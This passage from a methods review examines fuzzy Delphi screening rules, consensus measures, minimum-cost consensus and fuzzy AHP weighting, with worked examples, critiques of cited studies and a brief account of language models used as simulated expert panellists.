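The item's value then depends on how far the two triangles overlap.

- **No overlap** (C_U is at most O_L). The value is the midpoint of the means, (C_M + O_M) / 2.
- **A small overlap** (C_U − O_L is less than O_M − C_M). The value is the point where the triangles cross, (C_U × O_M − O_L × C_M) / ((C_U − C_M) + (O_M − O_L)).
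- **A large overlap** (C_U − O_L is more than O_M − C_M). The panel has not agreed, and the researcher asks again.

At a value x, the falling side of the conservative triangle has height (C_U − x) / (C_U − C_M), and the rising side of the optimistic triangle has height (x − O_L) / (O_M − O_L). Setting the heights equal and solving for x gives the formula for the crossing point.

Separate triangles mean agreement. If C_U is at most O_L, no expert's low number exceeds any expert's high number, so all the experts' ranges share at least one value. If the triangles overlap, at least one expert's range begins above the point where another's ends. The crossing curves of Ishikawa and colleagues had the same meaning for dates.

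Suppose five experts rate a technology on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the ranges 3–5, 4–7, 4–8, 5–8 and 6–9. The table shows this panel and two variations.

| Panel | C_M and O_M | C_U and O_L | Overlap | Gap between means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.28 and 7.26 | 6 and 5 | 1 | 2.98 | Crossing point, 5.57 |
| 3–5 becomes 3–6 | 4.28 and 7.53 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 3.25 | Midpoint, 5.91 |
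| 6–9 becomes 8–9 | 4.54 and 7.26 | 8 and 5 | 3 | 2.72 | Ask again |

Unlike a plain score, this procedure separates items that the panel considers unimportant from items on which the panel disagrees. Its weakness, as with the min-max rule, is that C_U and O_L each come from a single expert, so one person can send an item back for another round, as in the last row. A larger panel makes this more likely.

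The value also jumps where the triangles stop overlapping. If the expert with the range 3–5 raises the upper number to 5.99, the triangles cross at 5.99. If the expert raises it to 6 instead, the triangles no longer overlap, so the researcher switches to the midpoint and the value drops to 5.91. With a cut-off of 5.95, this slightly more favourable answer removes the technology from the list.

### The distance test

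Many studies, especially in Malaysia, use a procedure that measures agreement directly. *Designing the content of religious education learning in creating sustainability* sets out its three conditions. The first two rest on a distance d between an expert's triangle (n₁, n₂, n₃) and the panel's average triangle (m₁, m₂, m₃):

- d = √( ((m₁ − n₁)² + (m₂ − n₂)² + (m₃ − n₃)²) / 3 )

An item usually stays on the list if it meets all three conditions:

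1. the average of the experts' distances is at most 0.2;
2. at least 75 percent of the experts have a distance of at most 0.2;
3. the item's defuzzified score reaches a minimum, usually 0.5.

For the five experts, whose average triangle is (0.45, 0.70, 0.90), the distances are as follows.

| Answer | Gaps at the three corners | d | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (each of three experts) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.07 | Yes |
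| Very high | 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.25 | No |
| Low | 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.43 | No |

The average distance of 0.18 and the score of 0.68 both pass. But only three of the five experts, or 60 percent, gave ratings within 0.2 of the average, so the technology comes off the list.

The "very high" rating counts against the technology here in the same way as the "low" rating, because the test measures distance in either direction. If the expert who answered "very high" had answered "high" instead, the score would fall from 0.68 to 0.65, but the average distance would fall to 0.16 and four of the five experts would lie within 0.2. The technology would then pass all three conditions.

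Mohd Saiboon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an Emergency Clinical Handover Tool for Doctors*, used the test to decide what emergency doctors should tell the next shift about each patient. Ten emergency physicians rated 20 items on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 19 and dropped one, the patient's financial eligibility and insurance status, which failed every condition, with an average distance of 0.279, 50 percent agreement and a score of 0.257. They explain that patients at Malaysian government hospitals pay very little for emergency treatment, and add that the item might matter in a private hospital.

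The exact limits did not affect this result. The 19 surviving items scored between 0.860 and 0.967, so any minimum score from 0.26 to 0.86 would have produced the same list. Each also had at least 90 percent agreement. The researchers had drawn the items from published handover guidelines and discussed them with the same physicians before the rating, which is probably why so few were weak. The case shows that the procedure can remove an obvious misfit, but it gives little evidence of how the procedure handles close decisions.

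In borderline cases, the distance test can treat a divided panel as unanimous. On the five-point scale in *Defining the multifaceted roles of dental academics*, most neighbouring words are exactly 0.2 apart. If half the panel chooses "disagree" and half chooses "agree", the average is the triangle for the neutral answer, and every expert is exactly 0.2 from it. The average distance is then 0.2 and the agreement is 100 percent, so the item is rejected only because its score is 0.4. If half the panel is neutral and half strongly agrees, the distances are again 0.2, but the score is 0.6 and the item passes all three conditions.

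The limit on the average distance is also loose. A large panel whose answers were spread evenly over all five boxes of this scale, as if ticked at random, would have no common opinion, yet its average distance would be 0.23, only slightly above the limit. The 75 percent condition is much stricter, since only 40 percent of this panel would lie within 0.2.

### Where 0.2 and 75 percent come from

Researchers usually credit the limit of 0.2 to Cheng and Lin (2002), in *Evaluating the best main battle tank using fuzzy decision theory*. The paper is about choosing a tank, not screening a list. Experts rated the tanks in words, and Cheng and Lin used fuzzy Delphi to adjust each expert's rating until the panel met a consensus condition. They then averaged the ratings and ranked the tanks. Neither 0.2 nor 75 percent appears in the abstract.

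In that design, a failed test leads to further adjustment and the tank stays in the comparison, whereas most screening studies remove an item that fails. A limit that is sensible for deciding whether a moderator should continue may be a poor reason to discard a technology, because experts often disagree most about new technologies. *Validating and prioritizing key indicators for blended MOOC implementation* stays closer to the original idea, at least in its stated procedure, under which a failed indicator would need another round. One of its two example indicators reached only 60 percent agreement, while every indicator the researchers retained had passed in the first round.

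Any justification of 0.2 for tank ratings would also hold only for scales with similar spacing. On the dental academics' scale, 0.2 is one step between most neighbouring words. On the symmetrical five-point scale used for the five experts, one step in the middle is 0.25, so two experts who choose neighbouring words there exceed the limit. At the top of the seven-point scale that Rettenmeier and colleagues used, the step from "very important" to "extremely important" is only 0.13. Mohd Saiboon and colleagues chose seven points partly because, according to a source they cite, this gives a higher level of consensus. But a finer scale may raise measured consensus only because its triangles are closer together, without the experts agreeing more.

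Researchers often credit the 75 percent rule to Chu and Hwang (2008), *A Delphi-based approach to developing expert systems*, a paper on how to gather knowledge from several specialists for a computer program that imitates their reasoning. *Designing the content of religious education learning in creating sustainability* attributes the rule to the traditional Delphi method. Ordinary Delphi studies use such percentages, but they commonly count the people who tick the top boxes, whereas the distance test counts the people who are close to the average, wherever it lies. Of the five experts, four ticked one of the top two words, but three were close to the average.

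Mohd Saiboon and colleagues support 0.2 and 75 percent with citations and offer no argument for either. Other studies use other limits.

| Study | An item stays on the list if |
|---|---|
| *Application of Fuzzy Delphi in the Selection of COPD Risk Factors* | its score is at least 0.5 |
| Shahriar and colleagues | its score is at least the list's average |
| Liou and Vo | it is in the top fifth |
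| Mohd Saiboon and colleagues | d is at most 0.2, agreement is at least 75 percent and the score is at least 0.5 |

*Expert consensus on relevant topics for undergraduate paediatric dental curriculum* uses the same limits for distance and score but requires agreement above 70 percent. The effect of changing the agreement limit depends on the size of the panel. In a panel of five, limits of 70, 75 and 80 percent all require four experts. In a panel of 11, eight experts are 73 percent, which meets the dental study's limit but not the usual one. In a panel of 13, ten experts are 77 percent, which meets a limit of 75 percent but not 80.

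### Comparing answers with a fixed "agree"

Roldán López de Hierro, Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *A Fuzzy Delphi Consensus Methodology Based on a Fuzzy Ranking*, object to defuzzification, the conversion of fuzzy answers into ordinary numbers. They argue that this step loses the information that justified using fuzzy numbers, and that researchers take it because no method of ranking fuzzy numbers is generally accepted. They propose a procedure that needs no defuzzification.

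1. Before the survey, the moderator chooses a fuzzy number to stand for "agree". Theirs is (8, 9, 10) on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Each expert draws a trapezoid, as on the fuzzy rating scale, by moving four marks along a bar on a screen.
3. The moderator counts the experts whose answers rank at least as high as "agree".
4. The panel accepts an item if at least 80 percent of the experts meet this standard and nobody has left a comment on how to improve the item. Otherwise the moderator rewords the item and sends it out again with a report on the other experts' opinions.

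The ranking compares the alpha-cuts of an answer with those of "agree". At any one level, the answer ranks at least as high if both ends of its interval are at least as high as the corresponding ends of the interval for "agree". The answer meets the standard overall if this holds over a range of levels at least as long as the range over which the reverse holds. If both ranges have zero length, the moderator instead compares the sums of the corners.

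At level 0.8, the interval for the answer (7, 9.5, 10) runs from 9.0 to 9.6 and the interval for "agree" runs from 8.8 to 9.2, so the answer is higher at both ends. This is true at every level above two thirds. At lower levels the answer's interval extends further at both ends, so neither ranks higher. The answer therefore counts as agreement. The answer (8.5, 8.9, 10) does not count as agreement, because it ranks below "agree" at every level above zero. At level 0.9, for example, its interval runs from 8.86 to 9.01, which is lower at both ends than the interval for "agree", from 8.9 to 9.1.

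Comparing centroids would reverse these verdicts, because the centroids are 8.83 for the first answer, 9.13 for the second and 9 for "agree". Roldán López de Hierro and colleagues defend their ranking as closer to human intuition. A planner might still think that an expert who rules out anything below 8.5 is no less favourable than one who would accept 7.

One trial of the procedure used a Spanish translation of a questionnaire about the quality of dying in long-term care. Thirteen experts, eight of them nurses, judged 11 items. The 80 percent rule required at least 11 experts to agree on an item. Seven items reached that level in the first round, but the experts left 40 comments, at least one on every item, so the moderator revised all 11 items. Nine items passed in the second round and the other two in the third.

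| Item | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 percent, 4 comments | 84.6 percent, none | Settled |
| 3 | 100 percent, 1 comment | 100 percent, none | Settled |
| 4 | 46.2 percent, 8 comments | 76.9 percent, 3 comments | 84.6 percent, none |
| 6 | 92.3 percent, 3 comments | 76.9 percent, none | 84.6 percent, none |

Item 6 contradicts the paper's statement that agreement rose for all items, because it lost two supporters after the revision and finished below its starting level. The choice of limit also affected its result, since a 75 percent rule would have accepted it in the second round. The printed averages contain an error, though the decisions do not depend on them. An answer can rank as high as (8, 9, 10) only if the upper of its two best-fitting values is at least 9, so that value must average at least 9 for any item with 100 percent agreement. For one such item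 in the first round, the paper prints 8.8.

The procedure improves on the distance test because the experts specify the vagueness of their answers themselves, the moderator fixes the standard before anyone answers, and an enthusiastic rating cannot count against an item. If the moderator had chosen the triangle for "high" as the standard, four of the five experts in the running example would have met it, exactly 80 percent. The technology would have passed unless the "low" expert left a comment, in which case the panel would have seen the objection. With the stricter standard (0.8, 0.9, 1), which is (8, 9, 10) rescaled to run from 0 to 1, only the "very high" expert would have met it. The choice of fuzzy number for "agree" therefore matters as much as the choice of cut-off.

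The claim to preserve information is harder to accept, because the ranking reduces each trapezoid to a yes or a no, which discards more than the centroid would. An answer just above "agree" counts the same as a perfect 10, so two items with 85 percent agreement rank equally even if the experts favoured one much more strongly. A planner choosing ten technologies from fifty needs another way to order those that pass.

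The trial also did not test the procedure as a filter. The translators wanted to keep all 11 items and improve their wording, and they did so. When researchers screen technologies, rewording an item will help only if the experts misunderstood it, not if they understood and rejected it.

Researchers can also screen items on several considerations instead of a single number. In *Analysis of health risk factors in the petroleum and petrochemical industry*, an ordinary Delphi study, 20 experts rated possible indicators of workers' health in two rounds. After the first round, the researchers considered each indicator's average rating, the spread of its ratings, its overlap with other indicators, how easily a company could measure it, privacy concerns and the experts' written reasons. This gives researchers more discretion than a fixed cut-off, so readers can check the decisions only if the researchers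 publish the reason for each deletion.

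## Rounds, feedback and agreement

When a panel disagrees, the organisers of an ordinary Delphi survey send the experts a summary of the answers and ask again. In many fuzzy Delphi studies, the experts answer only once and an aggregation rule combines their differing answers. Researchers in another branch of fuzzy research measure how far the experts agree and calculate how each should change their answers to agree more.

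### One round or several

The practical reasons for using a single round are to save time and limit dropout. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, quote an estimate that a three-round survey typically takes three to four months. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, cite reports of studies that lost more than 90 percent of their panellists. Rowe and Wright note that nobody knows how dropout affects accuracy. The forecast should improve if the worst panellists leave, but those who leave may simply be the busiest.

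Chong and colleagues worried that dropping the rounds "could threaten the original values of the Delphi method", so they combined features of both versions in one procedure and tried it in a case study. Researchers who don't use fuzzy methods also skip rounds. In *Beyond Consensus*, Kim and Yeo (2018) found six Delphi studies in Malaysian social science journals, three of which used only one round, although panellists need at least two to see feedback and revise their answers.

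Fuzzy numbers can't replace the missing rounds. Anna can use a triangular fuzzy number to record that she is unsure when the battery will arrive, but she can learn only from a further round that Clara has tested it and that it overheats.

### What feedback contributes

A one-round fuzzy Delphi is what Rowe and Wright call a statistical group, in which people answer separately and someone combines the answers. In their review, Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical groups or first-round answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. The benefit depends heavily on the feedback participants receive between rounds.

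In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three ways of running the later rounds. Some panellists answered again without feedback, some saw the panel's means and medians, and some saw the other panellists' reasons but no averages. Forecasts improved most among those who saw reasons. These panellists were less inclined to change their answers, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. The others made larger changes that did not tend to improve their accuracy. Earlier experiments, in which the feedback was mostly averages alone, had found that it was no better than repeating the question, or was worse.

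The multi-round procedure of Kaufmann and Gupta sends each expert the differences between their dates and the panel's average, which is the kind of feedback with the poorest record. An organiser can probably drop those rounds with little loss, but if the experts never exchange reasons, the study lacks the part of Delphi with the best evidence behind it.

Adding rounds improves accuracy only up to a point. In one experiment accuracy rose until the fourth round and then levelled off, and in another it rose until the third and then fell. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend about three structured rounds, stopping when the answers are stable even if panellists still disagree. They write that adding rounds to force a consensus would be a mistake if panellists have good grounds for their different forecasts.

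Language models could run rounds at almost no cost. Researchers have begun to use them as panellists, so far without fuzzy numbers. Lorenz and Fritz had one model play five experts with different backgrounds. They asked such panels to predict how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity tests, hiding one result at a time. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the visible results. The panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the test, so they would make poor fuzzy numbers. These checks used a single round, so they did not test feedback. In two-round panels, the models agreed with human experts on most quantities. Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-based Delphi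 Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, ran five rounds with GPT-4o-mini but did not test for consensus. Speed and Metwally added Gemini 2.5 Pro as a respondent beside six senior experts in single-round studies of athletic training. In a separate test, the model had reproduced 95 percent of the conclusions in six published consensus documents.

### Measuring agreement

Fuzzy group decision research usually starts from comparisons instead of ratings. Each expert says how strongly they prefer one option to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A degree of 1 means a definite preference for the first option, 0.5 means indifference and 0 means a definite preference for the second. If Anna's preference for A over B is 0.7, her preference for B over A is 0.3. The table of all these degrees is her fuzzy preference relation.

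Kacprzyk, Fedrizzi and Nurmi (1992), in *Fuzzy Linguistic Majorities in Group Decision Making and Consensus Reaching*, argued that requiring unanimity for consensus is utopian, too rigid and often unnecessary. They proposed measuring how true it is that most of the important experts agree on almost all the relevant options. This requires a definition of "most" without a sharp threshold, which they called a fuzzy majority.

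Kacprzyk, Zadrożny and colleagues (2008), in *On Group Decision Making, Consensus Reaching, Voting and Voting Paradoxes*, define "most" by a membership function. If x is the share of people or items that meet a condition, then "most of them meet it" is true to degree

- 0 if x is at most 0.3;
- 2x − 0.6 if x is between 0.3 and 0.8;
- 1 if x is at least 0.8.

In one of their examples, three experts compare three options.

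| | Option 1 over 2 | Option 1 over 3 | Option 2 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expert 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With equal weights for all experts and options, the calculation has four steps.

1. For each pair of experts, find the share of comparisons on which they gave the same degree. Experts 1 and 2 match on two of three, as do experts 1 and 3. Experts 2 and 3 match on one of three.
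2. Apply "most" to each share. Two thirds becomes 0.73 and one third becomes 0.07.
3. Average the results over the pairs of experts: (0.73 + 0.73 + 0.07) / 3 = 0.51.
4. Apply "most" again: 2 × 0.51 − 0.6 = 0.42.

So "most pairs of experts agree on most comparisons" is true to degree 0.42. This is low, given that all three experts ranked option 2 first, option 1 second and option 3 last. Step 1 requires identical answers, so 0.6 and 0.7 count as disagreement. If the organisers accept differences of up to 0.1, every pair agrees on every comparison and the degree of consensus rises to 1.

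For this panel with unequal weights, Kacprzyk and colleagues report agreement of 0.35 when answers must match exactly and 0.06 when they may differ by 0.1. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because a looser test cannot lower agreement. It is lower because their formula divides by the number of expert pairs twice. Dividing once gives 0.53 for the exact test and 1 for the looser one.

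Under a tolerance, two experts can count as agreeing even though they would choose different options. Degrees of 0.45 and 0.55 differ by 0.1, as do 0.8 and 0.9, but only the first pair of experts would choose different options, because their degrees fall on opposite sides of 0.5. An organiser who needs a decision should therefore check which side of 0.5 each expert is on, as well as how far apart they are.

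### Choosing by a fuzzy majority

The same definition of "most" can pick a winner without any expert changing their mind. Kacprzyk and colleagues calculate the share of comparisons each option wins in each expert's table, average these shares over the experts, and apply "most" to the averages. In an example with four options and four experts, average shares of 0.83, 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08 become 1, 0.57, 0.07 and 0. The order stays the same because a higher share never gets a lower degree of "most". The conversion can change the ranking only by creating ties, since it gives 1 to every option above 0.8 and 0 to every option below 0.3.

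A fuzzy majority has more influence on the choice when it is used to filter options. Sukač, Talašová and Stoklasa (2016), in *A Linguistic Fuzzy Approach to the Consensus Reaching*, object that averaging can select an option on which important experts strongly disagree, or one that everybody rates badly if the others are worse. Their procedure goes down a list of standards that the planner orders in advance, such as "excellent according to almost all the important experts", then "excellent according to a majority", then "at least good according to almost all". It stops at the first standard that any option fully meets and uses the average only to choose among the options that meet it. If no option meets any standard, the planner chooses nothing. This suits a planner who funds new technologies and can keep the money when all the options are poor.

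### Telling experts where to move

In most consensus research, the goal is to raise agreement before the panel makes a choice. A program compares each expert's preferences with the panel's collective preference, identifies the experts who are furthest from it and the comparisons where they differ, and advises them to raise or lower their preference degrees on those comparisons. The experts answer again, and the cycle repeats until agreement reaches a target. In some systems, the program replaces the moderator entirely.

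Minimum-cost consensus replaces this trial and error with a single calculation. It finds the revised opinions that meet the agreement target with the smallest total weighted change, and the weights can differ between experts. The common version squares each expert's change and multiplies it by that expert's weight.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara rate their preference for battery A over battery B at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and the organisers want no two ratings more than 0.3 apart. Under a simple feedback rule, the organisers might tell the expert furthest from the mean to move halfway towards it, and repeat this until the panel meets the target.

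| | Anna | Ben | Clara | Mean | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 | |
| Furthest expert moves halfway to the mean, twice | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Minimum cost, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Minimum cost, Clara's weight three times Anna's | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Under the feedback rule, only Anna changes her estimate, whereas the minimum-cost solution with equal weights divides the change between her and Clara. Neither method uses any information about batteries. If Anna is right, the panel's mean in every row after the first is either further from the truth or unchanged.

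### The Hong Kong study

Kwok and Lau's *Modified Delphi-AHP Method Based on Minimum-Cost Consensus Model and Vague Set Theory* uses this calculation in a three-round Delphi on how a city should choose between traffic lights, roundabouts and other ways of controlling a road junction.

In round one, the experts suggest criteria. In round two, they compare the criteria in pairs, rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and give reasons. Each comparison has a degree for and a degree against, as an intuitionistic answer does. A program then calculates the smallest total change in opinions that would bring the panel to a target level of agreement, weighting each expert's change by their confidence. In round three, each expert receives the panel's ratings and views, along with a suggested new opinion that they are free to ignore.

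Kwok and Lau tested the procedure on nine hypothetical experts in three groups. Average similarity between the groups was 76, 78 and 85 percent on the three comparisons, and the suggested opinions raised all three to the 90 percent target. Agreement within the groups fell on six of nine measurements, but never below the target. The next table shows one group's answers on whether delay matters more than construction cost.

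| | Confidence | Original degrees for and against | Suggested degrees for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 8 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Expert 2 | 5 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
| Expert 3 | 3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.29 and 0.71 |

Expert 3 was not an outlier in this group and had given the same degree in favour as expert 1. But the program advises expert 3 to take the opposite view, because expert 3 is the least confident and the program penalises changes to that expert's judgement least. The gap between the degrees for and against shifts by 0.24, 0.36 and 0.62 for the three experts, roughly in inverse proportion to their confidence.

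Following the advice would also reverse the majority. Five of the nine experts originally put delay above cost, one rated them equal and three put cost first. If everyone complied, six would put cost first. The weighted average favoured cost from the start, by 0.54 to 0.44, because one group very strongly preferred it. A reader who saw only the 90 percent agreement would not learn that most of the panel originally put delay first.

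### Would experts comply, and should they?

The Hong Kong example can't show whether real experts accept such advice, because Kwok and Lau assume that all nine do. The evidence from ordinary Delphi surveys is mixed. None of Lukovac and Popović's 20 experts changed their answers in the third round. In Rowe and Wright's experiment, people who saw only averages changed their answers more than people who saw reasons, but their answers didn't become more accurate. Rowe and Wright interpret this as the influence of the group's norm, which changes more opinions than information does but improves them less.

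A computed target probably exerts the same pull more strongly, since each expert can see exactly which number would satisfy the organisers. Agreement reached this way is evidence that the experts responded to the request, but it is evidence about the technology only if they changed their answers because they learned something.

Using confidence as the cost makes sense if confident experts know more. Among the studies Rowe and Wright review, a few found that self-rated expertise had some validity, while others found no relationship with accuracy. The rule also gives panellists a reason to exaggerate, because an expert who doesn't want to be asked to revise a judgement can simply claim a confidence of 10.

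Minimum-cost consensus is easier to defend when the organisers want acceptance. Kwok and Lau's panel would include residents, councillors and green groups as well as engineers, and they may reasonably compromise over how much weight to give delay. They need a settlement that most of them can support, and calculating the smallest concessions required can help a mediator find one. This argument does not apply to forecasting when a reactor will work, because the date does not depend on what the panel concedes. Kwok and Lau themselves call for a mechanism to ensure that the consensus is a "good" one.

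Their round-three questionnaire contains both the experts' reasons and the suggested numbers, so even a trial with real people would not separate the effects of the two. Researchers could separate them by giving some panels only the reasons and others both the reasons and the suggested numbers, on questions with known answers.

### Arrow's theorem with fuzzy preferences

If the experts never agree, the planner still needs a group ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

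- it works whatever rankings the experts hold;
- if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too;
- the group's order of A and B depends only on how the experts compare A and B;
- no single expert always gets their way.

Majority voting can fail by producing a cycle. If three experts rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Kacprzyk and colleagues suggest that degrees of preference can break such a cycle, as in the following table, based on their example.

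| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (A-B-C) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expert 2 (B-C-A) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expert 3 (C-A-B) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

On the averages, C beats both A and B, and B beats A, so the group has a ranking: C, B, A.

Averaging degrees of preference also meets Arrow's four conditions, but it produces a table of degrees, which may not form a ranking. Whether Arrow's theorem still applies depends on how consistent that table has to be. In an ordinary ranking, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Fuzzy versions of this requirement set a minimum for the degree to which A is preferred to C.

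- **The lenient version** requires at least the degree for A over B plus the degree for B over C, minus 1.
- **The strict version**, called max-min transitivity, requires at least the smaller of the two degrees.

If the three experts hold their circular rankings with full conviction, so that every degree is 0 or 1, the averages are 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 1/3 for A over C. The lenient version requires the last average to be at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which it just meets. Averages always meet this condition if each expert's own answers do, because averaging preserves an inequality of this form. Arrow's impossibility therefore does not hold under the lenient version.

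The strict version requires the preference for A over C to be at least 2/3, so averaging fails. Theorists who require the group to be strictly consistent get results close to Arrow's, in which a small set of experts or one person holds the power, depending on how the theorists define a strict preference.

Arrow's theorem applies in full when the group's answer must be an ordinary ranking, as a planner's list of technologies usually must be. A rule for fuzzy preferences also has to handle panels whose members have sharp rankings, and Arrow's proof applies to those panels directly. The rule must therefore violate at least one of the conditions, usually the third. Kacprzyk and colleagues rank the options by adding up each one's average degrees against all the others, which always yields a ranking. For the table above, the totals are 1.07 for C, 1.03 for B and 0.90 for A.

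The printed example gives expert 2 a degree of 0.9 for A over B instead of 0.1, which contradicts that expert's ranking. The 0.9 raises A's total to 1.17 and moves A ahead of C, although no expert has changed their opinion of A against C. The same reversal can happen when the experts' answers are consistent.

The degrees of preference break the circle because they add information to the rankings, but this assumes that one expert's 0.9 means the same as another's. Expert 3 prefers C to B with degree 0.9. If this expert had the same ranking but wrote 0.6, B would beat both A and C with an average of 0.57, and the panel's first choice would change from C to B.

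## Weighting the criteria by pairwise comparison

A planner with a shortlist of technologies usually judges them on several criteria, such as cost, safety and speed of delivery, and these rarely matter equally. Few people can give safety an exact weight, such as 27 percent, but many can say that it matters somewhat more than cost. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Saaty developed in the 1970s, calculates weights from such comparisons, and its fuzzy version has become very popular. In *When should Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process be used*, Chan, Sun and Chung (2019) searched Google Scholar for "fuzzy AHP" and found 815 publications from 2006 and 4,600 from 2018. Most of the evidence so far suggests that the fuzzy version gives no better weights than the original.

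### From comparisons to weights

Experts make each comparison in words. On Saaty's scale, "equally important" counts as 1, "moderately more important" as 3, "strongly" as 5, "very strongly" as 7 and "extremely" as 9, with even numbers for answers in between. If safety scores 3 against cost, cost automatically scores 1/3 against safety. Four criteria need 6 comparisons and ten need 45.

Chan and colleagues use a case in which Turkish Airlines was choosing an enterprise resource planning system (software that ties together a company's accounts, stock and staffing) using four criteria. Each entry in the table gives the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's.

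| | References | Adequacy | After-sales | Know-how | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.195 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.276 |
| After-sales | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.391 |
| Know-how | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.138 |

If the comparisons were perfectly consistent, every entry in the table would be the ratio of two weights, and multiplying the table by the column of weights would give those weights times 4, the number of criteria. These comparisons are not quite consistent. After-sales service counts twice as much as adequacy, and adequacy twice as much as references, so after-sales service should count four times as much as references, but the table entry is 2.

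Saaty uses the principal eigenvector, the set of weights that the table still multiplies by one common factor, λmax. The after-sales row gives 2 × 0.195 + 2 × 0.276 + 0.391 + 2 × 0.138 = 1.61, which is about 4.12 times the after-sales weight of 0.391, and the other rows give the same factor.

The further λmax lies above the number of criteria n, the less consistent the comparisons are. The consistency index is (λmax − n) / (n − 1), here 0.121 / 3 = 0.040. Researchers divide it by the average index of randomly filled tables to get the consistency ratio. *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty and Tran, 2007) gives this average as 0.52 for three criteria, 0.89 for four and 1.11 for five, from 50,000 simulated tables. The airline's consistency ratio is therefore 0.040 / 0.89 = 0.045. Under Saaty's rule, ratios up to about 0.1 are acceptable,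 and an expert with a higher ratio is asked to reconsider the comparisons.

The rule can reject sensible answers and accept contradictory ones. Ahmed's doctoral thesis, *Computing with Words* (Sabancı University, 2019), gives an example of each. An expert who rates A over B at 6, B over C at 7 and A over C at 9 has answered sensibly, but the ratio of 0.23 fails the rule because perfect consistency would require rating A over C at 42, and the scale stops at 9. Another set of ratings passes with a ratio of 0.093, although it puts A over B, B over C and C over A.

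### Triangles in place of numbers

Advocates of fuzzy AHP base their case on experts' uncertainty. Kahraman, Çebi and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Recent Developments on Fuzzy AHP and ANP Under Vague and Imprecise Data* that an expert who is unsure of a value answer "between 3 and 4" or "around 5", which a fuzzy number can represent.

Van Laarhoven and Pedrycz published the first fuzzy version in 1983. Their method finds the fuzzy weights whose ratios come closest to the experts' triangular answers. It measures the gaps on a logarithmic scale, where "twice as important" and "half as important" are equally far from "equal". It can handle several experts and missing comparisons. Later researchers found that after the last step, which rescales the weights, the fit is no longer the best possible and the corners of a triangle can be in the wrong order.

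When one expert fills in a complete table with ordinary numbers, the solution to the same problem makes each criterion's weight proportional to the geometric mean of its row. Buckley extended this rule to fuzzy numbers in 1985. He used trapezoidal numbers, but most later studies use triangular ones.

1. Replace each comparison with a triangle. In the airline's case, 2 becomes (1, 2, 3) and 1/2 becomes (1/3, 1/2, 1).
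2. Take the geometric mean of each row, corner by corner, to get (l, m, u).
3. Add up the rows' results to get the totals (L, M, U).
4. Calculate each fuzzy weight as (l / U, m / M, u / L).
5. Take the centroids and rescale them to add up to 1.

The after-sales row contains (1, 2, 3) three times and (1, 1, 1) once, so its geometric mean is (1, 1.68, 2.28). The geometric means of the four rows add up to (2.78, 4.31, 6.33), which makes the fuzzy weight (0.158, 0.391, 0.821). Dividing its centroid, 0.4566, by the sum of the four centroids, 1.2394, gives a final weight of 0.368.

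| Criterion | Geometric mean of the row | Fuzzy weight | Final weight | Ordinary AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | (0.58, 0.84, 1.32) | (0.091, 0.195, 0.474) | 0.205 | 0.195 |
| Adequacy | (0.76, 1.19, 1.73) | (0.120, 0.276, 0.624) | 0.274 | 0.276 |
| After-sales | (1, 1.68, 2.28) | (0.158, 0.391, 0.821) | 0.368 | 0.391 |
| Know-how | (0.44, 0.59, 1) | (0.069, 0.138, 0.360) | 0.153 | 0.138 |

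Both methods rank the criteria in the same order, but the fuzzy weights are closer together. AHP works with ratios, and the midpoint between 1 and 3 in ratio terms is √3, or 1.73, so the triangular fuzzy number (1, 2, 3) acts like a slightly milder judgment than 2. Ordinary AHP with 1.73 in place of 2 gives after-sales service a weight of 0.360. Mixing 73 percent of these milder weights with 27 percent of the original ones reproduces all four of Buckley's final weights. Fujita and Smarandache point out that when the fuzzy numbers shrink to single points, Buckley's method becomes ordinary AHP with geometric means.

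The fuzzy weights are also much too wide to serve as ranges of possible weights. The upper corner for after-sales service, 0.821, comes from dividing its highest value, 2.28, by a total that includes its lowest value. Using 2.28 in the total as well, with the other three criteria at their lowest, gives a weight of only 0.56. The same correction raises the lower corner from 0.158 to 0.20.

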